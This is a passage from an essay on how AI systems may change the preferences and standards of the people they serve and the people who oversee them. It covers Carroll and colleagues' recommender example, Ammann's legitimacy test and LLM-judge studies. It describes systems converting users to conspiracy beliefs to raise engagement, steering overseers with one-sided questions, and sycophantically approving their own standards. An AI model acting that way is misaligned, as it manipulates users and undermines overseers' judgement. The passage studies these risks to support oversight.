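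In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now would score each showing at −100, but after the first he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further showing at 100. If leaving him alone always scores 0 and there are ten steps, ten showings total −1,000 by his original preferences and −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by the preferences he has at each step. A system that maximises the second total will therefore convert him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to pursuing this objective.

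The obvious remedy is to score every step by the preferences Bob started with, so that the system leaves his preferences alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. A therapy chatbot that served only the initial preferences of someone with unhealthy habits of thought might likewise encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. An overseer who judges every proposed standard strictly by her present one would lock in her own standard in the same way.

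The numbers alone don't show which preferences should count. Suppose the person is Gina, and the system plays her symphonies. She scores the first at −100, then starts to hear what is in them and scores the rest at 100. The arithmetic is the same, yet most people would think the system had benefited her. Carroll and colleagues make this point themselves, and conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to determine the right objective from the formal structure. They compare eight candidate objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either encourages influence that people would object to or is so cautious that it recommends doing nothing in many situations.

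They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. That is true, but when a friend helps badly, he usually hears about it from someone whose preferences he hasn't changed. A system that talks to millions of people may leave fewer such critics.

### How the change came about

Gina and Bob seem to differ in how they came to change. Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, builds on this thought in her 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that people's values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. Developers should therefore ensure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

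Ammann uses "legitimacy" to mean a property of the process that changes someone's values, not of the resulting values. She imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps going to concerts until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting. All three end up with the same taste, so an objection to Elsa's case has to be about how she acquired it. Ammann's provisional explanation is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed it, stopped it or turned back at any point, while Elsa couldn't. Finley falls in between, because nobody forced the videos on him but the company designed the system to keep him watching.

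An overseer can apply this test even when she can't decide whether the new standard is better. Because the test doesn't depend on that judgment, passing it doesn't show that the change is an improvement. The apprentice gangster passes, for example, because he directs his own training and could walk away. Ammann also accepts that the test will sometimes forbid a good change, such as turning everyone in the world against war at the press of a button, but she thinks giving up the test would risk something much worse.

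The practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns present a different difficulty. Nobody pressured them, and they could have stopped at any time, but the freedom to reverse a change in standards is of little use to people who haven't noticed the change.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take up Carroll and colleagues' problem and propose that developers regulate how a system influences people's preferences over time. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a person's sense of who she is to her most general values. One could then hold a deeper layer fixed and ask, for example, whether Bob's new appetite for conspiracies fits his lasting wish not to be fooled. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to develop coherently, with people's endorsement on reflection, and without manipulation. These conditions are sensible, but Elsa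 might meet the first two once the cult had finished with her, so the proposal depends mostly on the third. Somebody also has to decide what counts as manipulation, and people who disagree about the new standard may disagree about that too.

Kanwal and Tran also cite research showing that asking people what they prefer can affect their answer. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. So a system that asks its overseers which standard they hold may change that standard by asking.

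### Questions instead of answers

A system could also try to change an overseer's mind through reasoning she can follow. The Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, fears that people will let AI systems make their choices for them, as a kind of "autocomplete for life". He also opposes systems that nudge people towards good choices, because at the scale of AI use, nudging covertly shapes what everyone thinks. He proposes systems that ask questions, as Socrates did, and let people reach their own judgements.

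Galileo's argument about the two stones would work well as a series of questions, because a follower of Aristotle would revise his physics based on his own answers. An overseer who changed her standard this way would be relying on her own judgment, and she could repeat the reasoning the next day without the system.

But whoever chooses the questions can strongly influence the overseer's conclusion. A system trying to get an overseer to accept unreadable proofs could ask her only about the errors that human referees have made. Her answers might all be true and still leave her with a one-sided view. One precaution would be to have a second system, instructed to defend the old standard, ask its own questions. In discussing nudges, Koralus points out that for many choices, different but equivalent wordings produce roughly the same decisions. As a second precaution, then, an overseer could put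 the question to colleagues in several equivalent wordings and be suspicious if their verdict depended on the wording.

Questions also work best when the old standard contains a hidden inconsistency. Someone who consistently wants to understand proofs can answer every question about referees' mistakes without giving up that standard.

### When the system approves

Suppose a developer writes standards for a model, trains the model on them, and then asks it whether they are good. The model says yes. The training was meant to produce that answer, so a model trained on worse standards would probably say yes too, just as each copy of the auditor might prefer the penalty it was given.

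*Beyond Consensus* (2025) offers some evidence from a simpler task, in which 14 models gave feedback on 366 faulty programs and then judged the feedback. In the portion that people had labelled, most of the models accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the wrong feedback. At rates of exactly 96% and 25%, a model would also approve 75% of wrong feedback, so its approval would raise the probability that feedback is correct from 50% to only about 56%. Its disapproval would be over six times as likely for wrong feedback as for correct feedback, and would lower that probability from 50% to about 14%. These figures don't carry over from feedback on code to standards, but a tendency to agree would likewise make a model's approval of a standard weaker evidence.

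A developer should therefore pay more attention when a model objects to a document it was trained to accept. The objection may be noise or left over from earlier training, but the developer doesn't have to take the model's word for it. If the model says that two of the document's rules conflict, and gives a case in which nobody could follow both, people can check the case themselves. Such a reason is equally good whoever offers it. The same is true of reasons in favour of the document, though a model can easily produce plausible reasons for a document it was trained on.

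A model may also endorse a standard without applying it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations that reversed the criterion for judging each answer but kept the conversation and answer the same. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. Newer models may well do better, but an overseer who approves a new written standard should run a test like this before assuming that the system's judgements have changed to match.

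### What the old standard can still check

An overseer assessing a standard she doesn't hold can start with cases that nobody disputes. If the new standard rejects a proof that everyone has understood for a century, she has good reason to be suspicious of it. She learns less if the standard passes this test. In the earlier example, Jane believes a claim only if its probability is above 0.8, while Elizabeth needs only 0.6. If every settled case has a probability above 0.9 or below 0.3, they agree on all of them, and the test won't show that they disagree about a claim at 0.7. The settled verdicts may also be wrong. Anyone who had tested a new way of grading code by its agreement with SWE-bench Verified would have marked it down for accepting correct repairs that the benchmark's tests rejected.

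It also matters whose agreement an overseer measures. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to make several AI judges apply criteria alike by rewriting the criteria more clearly. The judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. An overseer who saw only the judges' verdicts might have mistaken their growing agreement for progress.

She can also ask whether the new standard solves something that counts as a problem under the old one. This check exposed both coding benchmarks, and she can use it without liking the new standard. But it finds only the problems that somebody looks for, and each task on SWE-bench Pro took five engineers. It also misses anything that counts as a problem only under the new standard. A mathematician who had never thought a proof needed to be rigorous, as Nora hadn't in her first week, would have seen no problem for rigour to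 solve.

Finally, she can preserve her ability to return to the old standard. She can write down her criteria before she sees what the system produces, mix old cases in with the new ones, and ask some colleagues not to use the system, so that their judgement doesn't change. These colleagues can tell her how far her standard has moved, but not whether she was right to change it, and giving them a veto would lock in the old standard along with its faults. The ability to return can also be lost over time. A company can promise to return to human review of code whenever it likes, but after ten years of relying on a benchmark, it may have nobody left who can recognise a good repair without one.
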